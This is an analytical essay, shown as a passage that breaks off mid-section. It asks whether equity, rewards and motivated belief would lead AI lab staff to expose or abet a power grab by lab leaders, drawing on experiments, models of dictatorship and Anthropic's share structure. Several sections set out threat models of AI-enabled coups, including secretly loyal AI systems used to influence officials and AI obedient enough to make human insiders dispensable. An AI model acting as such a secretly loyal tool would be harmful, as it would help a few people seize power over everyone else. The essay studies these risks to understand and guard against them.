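In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues on reporting lazy coworkers, workers who shared the profits filed about 0.3 more reports per coworker in each round than workers who did not, comparing coworkers who put in the same effort. Managers fined about 23% of workers with no reports, 61% of those with one and 91% of those with two.

Schmolke and Utikal mention a similar result from an experiment by Stikeleather (2016), in which better-paid employees were more likely to report theft from their company. In both cases the wrongdoing hurt whoever was paying the reporter, so the reporters' position was closer to that of the victims, 71% of whom reported player A, than to that of the gainers, 12% of whom did.

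Evidence from real employees also casts doubt on how well rewards work. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, offered some employees money for reporting absent colleagues. When the reports could have consequences for the colleagues, the reward backfired, and only 10% of employees reported. When Fiorin guaranteed that the government would never see the reports, the reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. The employees apparently objected to being paid only when their reports could get a colleague into trouble.

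Rewards can also discourage people who don't qualify for them. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg found in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017) that reward programmes sometimes led to less reporting than no programme at all. According to Scheetz and colleagues, this can happen when a case falls short of the threshold for a reward. Someone who would have reported out of conscience may start to think of reporting as paid work, and decide against it when there is no reward.

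These results don't contradict Butler and colleagues' finding that rewards generally helped. Reporting a manager who has harmed the public is different from reporting a colleague who missed work, and the students in California had known their manager for less than two hours. But the results are a good reason not to assume that the jump from 17% to 46% would occur among people who have worked together for years.

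### Small sums and stated intentions

The student experiments involved tiny sums. A player who profited in Schmolke and Utikal's game gained one euro, and an employee in Butler and colleagues' game gained at most $3. No experiment can give people $10 million and threaten to take it away, so researchers have to guess how people would react to a stake of that size from their reactions to much smaller ones.

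The rewards were generous, since fifty points was two and a half times what player B had gained from the misconduct. The same ratio would mean a $50 million reward for an engineer who expected to gain $20 million from a power grab.

The harm was also small. Player C lost two euros, and a member of the public lost a dollar for each manager who broke the law. Someone who wouldn't spend 30 cents to report that might still give up a fortune to stop a coup. The low stakes could therefore make participants seem either more or less willing to report than lab staff would be, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

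The groups were also small. Without an incentive, 2 of 17 gainers reported, which gives a rough 95% interval of 3% to 34%. The difference between victims and everyone else is too large to be explained by the small groups alone, and Schmolke and Utikal found it again in their other experiment. The exact percentages are not reliable enough to use as forecasts.

Most of the decisions were also hypothetical to some degree. In both student experiments, participants said in advance what they would do if the misconduct occurred, and the researchers then carried out some of those decisions for real money. Only about 8% of the managers in Butler and colleagues' experiment broke the law, and someone actually reported it in 3 of the 103 firms. Butler and colleagues cite a review which found that effects observed with this method also appear when people decide on the spot. Still, deciding in advance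 is calmer than facing a real manager who has just done something wrong.

The stock studies are weaker in this respect because Scheetz and colleagues' participants only imagined the situation and lost nothing by giving an admirable answer. Schmolke and Utikal cite a 2005 review by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran as evidence that intentions to report are only loosely related to actual reporting. They also describe a 2010 survey by Feldman and Lobel in which people predicted that they would be more likely than others to report wrongdoing. Scheetz and colleagues' option holders rated their likelihood of reporting at 5.7 on a scale where 7 meant "extremely likely", whereas only about one in six of Butler and colleagues' employees would report without a reward when reporting cost them $2.50. A survey in which AI lab staff promised to expose a power grab would therefore be poor evidence that they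 would do it.

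## How a stake changes what staff believe

The engineer in the worked example knew that the leaders were planning something wrong and only had to decide whether to report it. A stake can also affect whether she sees anything wrong at all. Suppose the leaders ask her to set up private access to a new model for five of them. She might see this as the start of a power grab, or as a sensible precaution in a race the lab has to win. If she sees it as a precaution, she will think there is nothing to report and won't feel guilty about staying silent.

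### When a whole organisation ignores bad news

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models how people who share a project can all talk themselves out of bad news about it. Each member of the group decides whether to keep working on the project, which costs c. The project pays θ per unit of effort, and member i ends up with

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Effort is either 0 or 1, and 1 − α measures how much each member's payoff depends on what the others do. The project is good (θ is positive) with probability q and bad otherwise.

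The members first see the same news about which kind of project it is. If the news is bad, each member either accepts it or puts it out of mind, which Bénabou calls denial. Each then decides whether to work. Until the results arrive, they enjoy or dread what they expect to happen, and a number s measures how much those feelings matter to them.

Denial gives people more hope if they rarely do it. Someone who normally faces bad news but puts it out of mind this once ends up certain that the project is good. Someone who always denies bad news knows he does, so denial only returns him to his initial belief that the project is good with probability q.

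As an invented example, suppose θ is 10 for a good project and −10 for a bad one, q is 80%, the effort of working counts as a loss of 1, and s is 0.25. A fifth of each member's payoff depends on their own effort and four fifths on their colleagues'. The table shows how one member fares when bad news arrives, if he has always treated such news the way his colleagues do.

| | Member accepts the news | Member denies it |
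| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleagues accept the news | 0 | −0.5 |
| Colleagues deny it | −10 | −9.5 |

This member always loses 3 by denying the news, 1 in effort and 2 from working on a bad project. If his colleagues accept the news and stop working, denial makes him certain of a payoff of 10, but the pleasant hope this gives him is worth only 2.5, so he accepts the news too. If they carry on, he will lose 8 whatever he does. Accepting the news then means dreading that loss, which feels like losing another 2. Denial replaces the dread with hope worth 1.5, based on an 80% chance that the project is good. Denial is now worth 3.5 to him, more than the 3 he loses by it, so he denies the news too. The same people with the same news could therefore all accept it and get 0, or all deny it and get −9.5.

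Other people's denial is contagious when it harms you, because the harm makes the truth harder to bear. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If colleagues' misplaced optimism helps you, as it might in a sports team, the truth is less painful and you have less reason to avoid it.

Denial spreads more easily when each member's payoff depends heavily on the others. Both outcomes in the example can sustain themselves only if (1 − q)(θ_good − θ_bad) is smaller than (1 − α)(−θ_bad). Here those values are 4 and 8, so the condition holds. If 70% of the payoff depended on the member's own effort, a member in denial would lose 8 and gain at most 3.25, so everybody would accept the bad news.

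Equity in a large company is close to the extreme case, because one engineer's work barely affects the value of her shares. Bénabou also expects more denial where people can't easily leave or sell, and staff with unvested or locked-up shares are in that position.

Beliefs also tend to spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager ignores a danger, but the manager loses little if a worker ignores one. In the model, workers therefore copy the manager's attitude to bad news much more than the manager copies theirs. If a lab's leaders sincerely believe their plan is necessary, their staff may come to believe it too, without pressure or bribes.

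Groups don't welcome someone who insists on bad news, because listening would spoil everyone's hopes. Even so, the group would benefit from agreeing in advance to protect dissenters, because people gain less from denial if they expect the truth to come out anyway. This reason to protect whistleblowers is separate from compensating them for lost pay.

The model fits the danger of an unsafe AI system better than that of a power grab. If a system is unsafe, colleagues who keep building it put the engineer at risk too, and denial could spread as in the example. But a power grab might make her rich. Denial could then spread only if she expected the power grab to leave her worse off, perhaps because she fears her leaders or would feel guilty. If she expects to gain and feels no guilt, her financial stake is enough to keep her quiet without denial.

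Real cases of collective denial are hard to prove. Bénabou points out that employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its stock on its last day. He also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues (2012), which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts covering other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. People who knew that prices would collapse would not have bought then.

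### Taking a side

Experiments give firmer evidence that interests change beliefs, because researchers can assign the interests at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. Half played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the driver. Before negotiating, they guessed what a judge had awarded and earned money or course credit for a good guess.

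The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the experiment, students playing the motorcyclist guessed $21,783 more on average than students playing the driver. When students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling students about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

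A personal stake also shifts people's sense of fairness. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person worked seven hours for $25 and another worked ten. Participants thought fair pay for the ten hours was $35.24 when they imagined having worked them themselves, but $30.29 when the other person had.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) found biased views of fairness in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards, and linked them to strikes. It concludes that the bias comes from people evaluating information selectively. An earlier experiment using an accident case, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), was designed to test this by telling some students which side they were on before they read the case and others only afterwards. The theory was that it is easier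 to read evidence selectively than to change an honest estimate already made. Lab staff are like the students who learned their side first, because they have usually been on the lab's side for months or years by the time they come across a suspicious project.

The students had money or grades at stake, but taking a side can be enough to change what people believe. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 people into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of an invented company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers gave an estimate of the company's value that their clients never saw. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

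The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both averages were about $4 million off, but the advisers thought their role had moved their estimates by less than $1 million. Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from a high or low price. Paying advisers according to the price, or letting clients reward them afterwards, made no significant difference. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

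Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors on difficult accounting questions. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is small, but the auditors were only imagining who they worked for.

Debaters show the same bias in a setting they know well. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions. Organisers randomly choose which side each team argues, and teams get 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their side and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile.

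These effects remained after debaters heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the prize for accurate answers was raised from €5 to €50. The evidence that debaters changed which charities they gave money to was weak, so their moral views may have moved less than their factual ones. Still, lab staff argue for their employer for years, to job candidates, officials and their own families, without being reassigned to the other side as debaters are.

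### Owning shares

None of these experiments involved owning part of a company. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) tested whether owning shares changes people's political views. Before Israel's March 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to be offered Israeli or Palestinian shares, or money to invest in shares. The other 309 were the control group. The holdings were worth about $50 or $100 and tracked real prices for up to seven weeks. Each week, owners could trade up to 10% of their holding, and lost that 10% if they made no decision.

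In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, and 25% for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. The offer of shares lowered the vote for the right by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the vote for the left by 4 to 6. The political surveys were separate from the financial ones. Only 8 of the 840 people who had taken up the offer mentioned politics or the election when asked what researchers could learn from the study.

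About a third of the owners had to sell everything before election day, and their votes shifted at least as much as the other owners' did. This suggests that the owners weren't simply voting for their portfolios, even though peace talks tend to raise share prices in the region. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market made people more aware of what the conflict was costing the economy. Some effect on voting intentions remained a year later.

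If lab equity works the same way, an employee who sells her shares may keep the opinions she formed while she owned them. Selling immediately removes a financial reason for silence from the inequality, but it might do much less to encourage an employee to speak up if she has come to believe that her lab deserves to win.

The share owners in the study became more aware of a risk, so it does not show that shares blind people to danger. It also can't separate the effect of owning shares from that of following prices every week, which the control group had no reason to do. The effect may depend on which risks the shares draw attention to. Someone with a broad index fund might think more about what a coup would do to the economy, while someone with shares in a single lab might think more about its rivals. If this guess is right, the type of share would matter as much as the amount.

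A natural experiment in Argentina suggests that gaining property shifts people's beliefs towards ones that suit owners. In *The Formation of Beliefs*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007) studied squatters on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, some of whom got legal title to their land for reasons unrelated to their own characteristics. Those who got title reported beliefs more favourable to free markets than those who didn't.

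*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) provides the best evidence that owners don't simply see what they want to see. Participants bought three of six identical goods and then watched all six prices for 15 rounds. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising in price, which participants had to estimate, with a $1 bonus for accuracy. They were more optimistic about goods they owned than about the others after price rises, and more pessimistic after price falls. Their estimates for the goods they didn't own were close to what the evidence justified.

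In a second experiment, owners of battery chargers at first valued them more highly than non-owners did. Good customer reviews roughly doubled that gap and bad reviews eliminated it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own*. Hartzmark and colleagues attribute the pattern to owners focusing on the latest news about what they own.

Equity could make staff too confident in a lab after its valuation has risen 15-fold in a year, and too gloomy about it after a scandal. Gloomy staff might be more willing to believe the worst of the leaders.

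These results seem to contradict Bénabou's model, in which people avoid bad news about something they depend on. One difference is that the participants had to see the price changes on the screen, and the changes were hard to explain away. Real investors can avoid looking, and Bénabou cites a finding that far more people check their portfolios online on days when the market is up. An engineer can likewise avoid asking what a colleague's restricted project is for, and if she finds out, the answer will probably be more open to interpretation than a falling price.

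### Status and mission

The case of the advisers on a fixed fee suggests that an employee can be biased towards a lab without owning any of it. One source of this bias is status. A senior researcher's reputation at a leading lab depends on the lab's work having been worth doing. If the work turns out to have helped a few people seize power, she loses both her reputation and her influence, so she has a motive to doubt evidence that it did.

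A sense of mission works in a similar way. Many people join a lab because they think its success will be good for the world, and they may have given up other careers for it. Their stake is the outcome they have worked for. It doesn't vest, and they can't sell it or spread it across other companies. Charitable pledges add to this stake, because the lab's success then also funds other causes that staff care about.

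The belief most likely to excuse a power grab is that somebody worse would otherwise take power first. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and still held shares in OpenAI, and one person's impression can't show how common the belief is.

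Even without greed, such a belief can change the decision. Suppose the engineer from the worked example values stopping the plan at $60 million, above the $52.5 million at which she would disclose. Her shares, job and conscience stay the same, but she becomes convinced that if her leaders fail, there is a 50% chance that a rival will seize the same power and do just as much harm. Stopping her leaders is now worth only $30 million to her, so she stays silent.

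The belief that rivals are close behind and less scrupulous may also be true, and an engineer who takes it into account isn't necessarily fooling herself. But she has to judge whether it's true when she has a lot to gain from one of the answers, and much of her information about rivals may come from the leaders who want her help.

### Did the belief come before the stake?

A simpler explanation for why lab staff believe in their lab is that people who didn't believe in it never applied. Bénabou mentions a model by Van den Steen (2005) in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. The mortgage managers who bought houses at the peak may likewise have gone into that business because they were optimistic about housing.

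The experiments show that an interest can change beliefs, since the researchers or organisers assigned the sides at random. The effects in the field were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation among the debaters and about five percentage points among the voters. Self-selection could easily produce bigger differences between lab staff and everyone else. But on two of the three measures, the sides that debaters had held for 15 minutes divided them more than their own politics did. It is unclear whether self-selection or the stake has the larger effect at AI labs, and both could matter, since believers could join and then become surer because of their stake.

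To separate selection from the effect of equity, a researcher could survey candidates before they receive an offer, including those who later turn it down, and ask the same questions a year or two later. If selection explains everything, people who join should already be more favourable to the lab's dominance than those who decline, and the gap should not grow. If it does grow, colleagues or daily work could be the cause instead of equity, so the survey should also include contractors who work on the same teams without shares. It would also have to follow people who leave, because if doubters left, the remaining staff would look more favourable on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

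Share prices offer a better test. Suppose a lab grants each new engineer $2 million of stock at the latest valuation, and a funding round then doubles that valuation. An engineer hired the week before the round gets twice as many shares as one hired the week after, though the two probably had similar beliefs when they applied. If engineers hired before the round come to view the lab's dominance more favorably than those hired after it, the larger stake is the likely reason. Some recruits might see the round coming and hurry to join, but a lab could check for this using their application dates.

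If equity leads staff to believe that their lab should win, giving them smaller grants or letting them sell their shares earlier would leave more people able to recognise a power grab. But if staff joined because they already believed this, changing the equity would do little, and the lab would need to hire some people who doubt it.

### Offering a reward to someone who sees no wrong

A reward can change the decision of the engineer who thinks a rival might do the same. If M is $30 million, disclosing would cost her $4.5 million more than she gains from it, so she would disclose for any reward above that amount.

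A reward gives almost no incentive to a colleague who sees nothing wrong with the plan, because he doesn't believe he has any evidence of an offence. Suppose he has the same stake, puts no value on stopping the plan, and thinks there is a 2% chance that an authority would decide it was an offence. A $20 million reward is then worth $400,000 to him on average, but he would need $10.5 million to disclose, so the reward would have to be $525 million. He probably would never do this calculation, because people don't usually wonder what they could earn by reporting something they approve of.

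This limits what rewards can achieve in a small group. Suppose 20 people know about a plan and a reward raises each one's chance of speaking from 2% to 4%. If all 20 think the plan is wrong, the chance of exposure rises from 33% to 56%. If 15 of them see nothing wrong and would never speak, the chance of exposure rises from 10% to 18%. The leaders choose whom to tell, and they would presumably choose people who believe in the plan.

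Paying people to be accurate doesn't reliably correct their beliefs either, as the advisers and debaters showed. Making students list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, though this was tested on guesses about a court award, not on loyalty to an employer. The closest equivalent at a lab would be to have new employees write down, before they receive any equity, what they would count as a power grab. An engineer who had written "private access for a few leaders" on her first day would find it harder to call such access a precaution three years later.

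## Judging whether a promised share in a lab's dominance would be paid

An engineer who recognises a power grab may keep quiet because she expects a share of what the leaders win. In the worked example, she valued that share at $20 million. But the payment is due only after the leaders succeed, when they may no longer need her and courts may be unable to make them pay.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Someone has a reason to make a promise now but will have no reason to keep it later, and everyone can see this in advance. Even leaders who now sincerely intend to pay 1,000 people may decide in two years that they have better uses for the money.

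Businesses usually solve the problem with contracts, because a court can force the side that has already benefited to pay. No court would enforce a contract for a share in a coup, and a group that had seized the state would control the courts anyway. Dictators and their allies can't rely on courts to enforce their promises to each other either, so research on how dictators keep supporters is the best available guide.

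Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power. A ruler shares spoils by handing out money or jobs. He shares power only if he also gives his supporters something that makes breaking the deal worse for him, such as control over some policy decisions or an outside body that can enforce the deal. Where institutions are too weak for that, the deal can still hold if the supporters have force of their own. By this distinction, a lab that grants its staff equity is sharing spoils.

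### From 1,000 supporters to ten

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with several co-authors, explains how much a ruler has to pay his supporters. To stay in power, he needs the support of a certain number of people, called the winning coalition. They come from a larger pool of people who could fill the same role, called the selectorate. A rival can try to lure coalition members away, but they know that he may later replace them with others from the pool. The easier they are to replace, the riskier it is for them to switch sides, and the less the ruler has to pay them.

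Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A lab's leaders have seized a state and collect $10 billion a year from it. They need 1,000 supporters from a pool of 2,000, and a rival would take over if those supporters defected. The rival could offer them all of the first year's money, which is $10 million each. In every later year, each defector would have a 50% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, at the pay supporters get now. Supporters value money at 10% less for each year they wait, so a payment of x every year is worth 10x today, of which 9x comes from later years.

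Staying loyal is therefore worth 10x, and defecting is worth $10 million + 4.5x. The two are equal when x is about $1.8 million, so the leaders must pay each supporter at least that much every year.

Now suppose AI systems take over most of the work, and the leaders need only ten supporters from the same pool. A rival could offer each of the ten $1 billion in the first year, but each would have only a 0.5% chance of a place in any later year. To match that offer, the leaders have to pay each of them about $100 million a year. The ten are 55 times better off than before and the other 990 former supporters get nothing, while the leaders' total bill drops from $1.8 billion to $1 billion. If only 20 people could do those ten jobs, the leaders would have to pay each of the ten $182 million, because they would be harder to replace.

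A supporter who had no idea whether she would be among the ten could expect $1 million a year on average, a bit more than half of what she got before. But most supporters would have some idea. An engineer whose work the AI systems had taken over could be fairly sure she was one of the 990.

### Supporters who can no longer threaten the ruler

The ten get rich in this example only because a rival could use them to take over. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who may use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat restrains him in a contested dictatorship, but in an established one he has so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that legislatures and ruling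 parties can help a dictator share power with his allies, but only if the allies could credibly rebel.

Dictators have had good reason to fear their allies. Regime insiders overthrew nearly half of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two thirds of these dictators lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders were responsible for more than two thirds of those removals.

AI could remove this threat. Suppose the AI systems obey the leaders so reliably that the rival would have only a 1% chance of winning even if all ten supporters defected. Suppose also that the defectors would get nothing if the rival lost. The last row of the table shows what the leaders would then have to pay.

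| Supporters needed | Rival's chance if they defect | Yearly pay per supporter | Total yearly bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100% | $1.8 million | $1.8 billion |
| 10 | 100% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 10 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |

The amount falls from $100 million to $1 million because these ten people can no longer do much to leaders who underpay them. The number of supporters the leaders need doesn't explain the fall, since the leaders still can't do without these ten people's work.

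### Why AI makes the promise less credible

"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup if AI can replace the people whose cooperation coups have always required. The paper focuses on the danger to everyone else, but employees who hope to profit from the coup also have reason to worry, because the AI systems that let the leaders manage without soldiers and officials could let them manage without engineers too.

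Lab staff probably have the most bargaining power shortly before the plan succeeds, while the leaders still need people to train the model and set up private access. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If this works, any lab will need its researchers less, whether or not its leaders have bad intentions.

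However, the number of people needed might stay well above ten. Leaders who weren't sure their AI systems were loyal would want people to check them, and those people could sabotage the systems or change whom they obey. Power plants and chip factories also need staff for now. So the promise is more credible if the leaders have to seize power with unreliable AI than if they can wait until the AI is good enough to run nearly everything.

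### Money and votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows that employees with shares could do little to protect themselves by voting, because money and control go with different kinds of shares. The table combines the company's description with Lichtenberg's (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim to money | Votes |
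| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and probably staff | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
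| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Anthropic warns that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how the Class F share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the split among the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But seven yes-or-no votes can't tie, so a deadlock would require a co-founder to abstain or leave.

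Staff options and stock units presumably turn into Class A shares, since employees can sell their shares on the stock exchange and Class N is mainly for business partners. At the listing price, an engineer with $10 million of stock would own about 120,000 shares, or less than 0.001% of the company. Even if every other Class A holder voted with her, the co-founders could outvote them.

Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. An ordinary employee could hold $44 million of stock, about the average at the listing, and have almost no say in it.

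The Class E shares might give staff some influence. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report published in Business Standard before the filing, described them as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes them as votes on "specified protections". The trust elects most of the board, which can normally dismiss a chief executive. If Mowshowitz is right that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust, staff who suspected a power grab could refuse to help the co-founders do so. But these votes could only help staff prevent a takeover, not collect a payment after one, because the leaders could then ignore the board.

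Ordinary shareholders had a little more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, investors with voting preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. The common shareholders' two directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, so this had not produced an independent check either. The Class F share now carries the power to fill the seats that the trust does not.

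Investors can also influence a company by refusing it more money. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Large investors may therefore keep some influence over Anthropic for years, but an engineer whose wealth consists of its shares has no new money to withhold.

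### What a share is worth without a court

A share is a legal claim to part of whatever the company pays out. It also lets its owner sue if the directors break the rules, but it doesn't make her the owner of any of the company's computers or models. If the courts stopped enforcing the claim, she would have nothing she could use or sell.

Leaders who controlled the courts could take away most of the value of other people's shares without cancelling them. They could issue themselves nine new shares for every existing one and pay nothing for them, which would cut the value of the engineer's $10 million holding to $1 million. Or they could move the models to a new company of their own and leave the old one empty. Today, shareholders could sue to stop either.

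The engineer might expect a successful plan to wipe out her $10 million rather than bring her a $20 million gain. She should then disclose if she valued stopping the plan at $22.5 million or more, compared with $52.5 million in the original example. On this view, most of her stock gives her a reason to want the plan to fail.

Even with honest courts, employees could lose much of the payout they expected. Once AI systems could do their work, a lab could dismiss them, and they would forfeit their unvested shares. At Anthropic's listing, those included all the restricted stock units. Anthropic's directors also have some freedom over who gets the profits, because the company is a public benefit corporation and they must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

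### Why leaders might pay anyway

Some leaders would want to keep a loyal circle around them. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* that a dictator benefits from a credible deal with his ruling clique because it makes him less vulnerable to conspiracies and coups. A ruling party can make the deal credible if it really controls who gets political positions and people expect the party to last. A lab's leaders might likewise let a committee of senior staff control appointments, though the committee would need some way to stop the leaders from abolishing it.

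An enemy outside the group can also make it safer for a ruler to share power. *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020) gives the example of Malaysian business elites who feared communist rule. A ruler facing a strong threat from the masses could safely share power with elites like these, because they didn't want the masses to win either. Lab staff who had helped with a coup might fear prosecution if the old government returned, so the leaders could trust them enough to keep them. But the leaders would still need a reason to pay them well, because people with nowhere else to go will stay for less.

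Leaders could also pay early. Giving 20 insiders $20 million each would cost $400 million, about a third of one percent of what Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales. The insiders would have the money before the leaders stopped needing them, but the leaders would then have to trust them to stay quiet. Monthly payments would largely solve this, since either side could stop if the other broke the deal. This arrangement would work until the leaders no longer needed the insiders' help or silence. An employee paid this way doesn't have to believe any promise about the distant future, so doubt that the leaders would keep one gives her little reason to refuse. But large unexplained payments leave records that an auditor might notice.

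The promise is most credible if the leaders can gain control without breaking the legal system. They might use secretly loyal AI systems to influence officials while courts and stock exchanges carried on as before. Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares have the same economic rights, so leaders who still needed Amazon and Google would find it hard to make staff's shares worthless without doing the same to those companies' shares. An engineer with vested stock would in effect rely on the bargaining power of these much larger investors.

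### What capital would be worth after advanced AI

Even if the leaders respected property rights, the promise would be worth little if capital lost its value. But Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. Patel thinks inequality will probably keep growing until the heirs of the shrewdest and most patient AI investors own practically everything, including other galaxies.

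If they are right, an engineer who loses her shares by disclosing gives up more than their current price, because she can't earn the money back once nobody pays for human work. Staff who expect this future could therefore be reluctant to risk their equity, even if they already have enough money to live on.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that this future is plausible. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he sees a contradiction in assuming that AI does everything while property law stays stable. He considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world where a few people hoard all the capital. He also expects people to find new work that others value, as they did when farming jobs disappeared. If so, people would still earn wages, and losing their shares would be less disastrous.

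Thompson's objection about property law is especially strong for a power grab, because seizing a state directly attacks the legal order that protects shares. If AI dominance made the engineer's $10 million of stock worth 100 times as much but left only a 1% chance that anyone honoured it, the stock's expected value would still be $10 million. But if she had $1 million in other savings and her utility were logarithmic in wealth, that gamble would add only about one thirty-fifth as much to her well-being as a certain $10 million.

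Economists have not settled the wider debate over AI and inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists several questions it depends on, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays taxes. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that participants often leave key assumptions unstated, some of them false or even absurd. Albrecht reports that Trammell and Patel see a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Such a tax would reduce what staff could keep even if the courts protected every share.

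### Who should discount the promise most

An employee can judge the promise by asking what she could do to the leaders if they broke it. A rank-and-file engineer whose work AI will soon be able to do, and whose shares are mostly unvested, could do almost nothing, so she should discount the promise most, especially if the plan involves force. Staff who care more about the lab's mission than about money have the same problem, because they could not make the leaders use their power well or give it back.

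Someone who controls access to the AI systems has more reason to expect payment, but the leaders also have more reason to get rid of him. Even an Anthropic co-founder could be outvoted if four of the other six voted together. People who get cash as they go, and those with vested shares in a lab that comes to dominate legally, have the least reason to doubt the promise.

However, co-optation depends on what staff expect to receive, and people with a stake may be too optimistic to make this calculation. The engineer who hopes for $20 million from a violent takeover should probably expect almost nothing, but if she spoke up, she would forfeit unvested shares worth $4 million today.

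## Checking the prediction against what AI lab staff have done

Since 2023, staff at AI labs have threatened to resign together, signed open letters, funded their bosses' political opponents and given up unvested shares. If a stake in the lab makes people loyal, those with the most to lose should mostly have backed their leaders or kept quiet. The table lists the main episodes up to December 2026.

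| Episode | Stake of the people involved | Hidden wrongdoing revealed? | Known cost to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI staff demand Sam Altman's return, November 2023 | Equity that many hoped to sell soon | No | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's exit agreement, 2024 | About $1.7 million of vested equity | No | None in the end |
| Somebody gives the exit agreements to a journalist, May 2024 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
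| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Unknown | Very little | None known |
| Court brief by former OpenAI staff, April 2025 | Unknown | Some past assurances by leaders | None known |
| OpenAI staff oppose Greg Brockman's political donations, 2026 | OpenAI equity | No | About $31,000 each for seven donors |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Equity in several labs | No | None known |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Unvested Anthropic equity, some OpenAI equity | No | All his Anthropic equity |
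| OpenAI dismisses three employees, October 2026 | Unknown | Unclear | Their jobs and any unvested equity |
| Anonymous sources describe disputes at both labs, November 2026 | Unknown | Some details of unreleased models | None known |

### The petition to bring back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman and said little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, which relies on the recollections of the company's president, Greg Brockman, reports that about 95% of staff signed a petition to reinstate him and Altman. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

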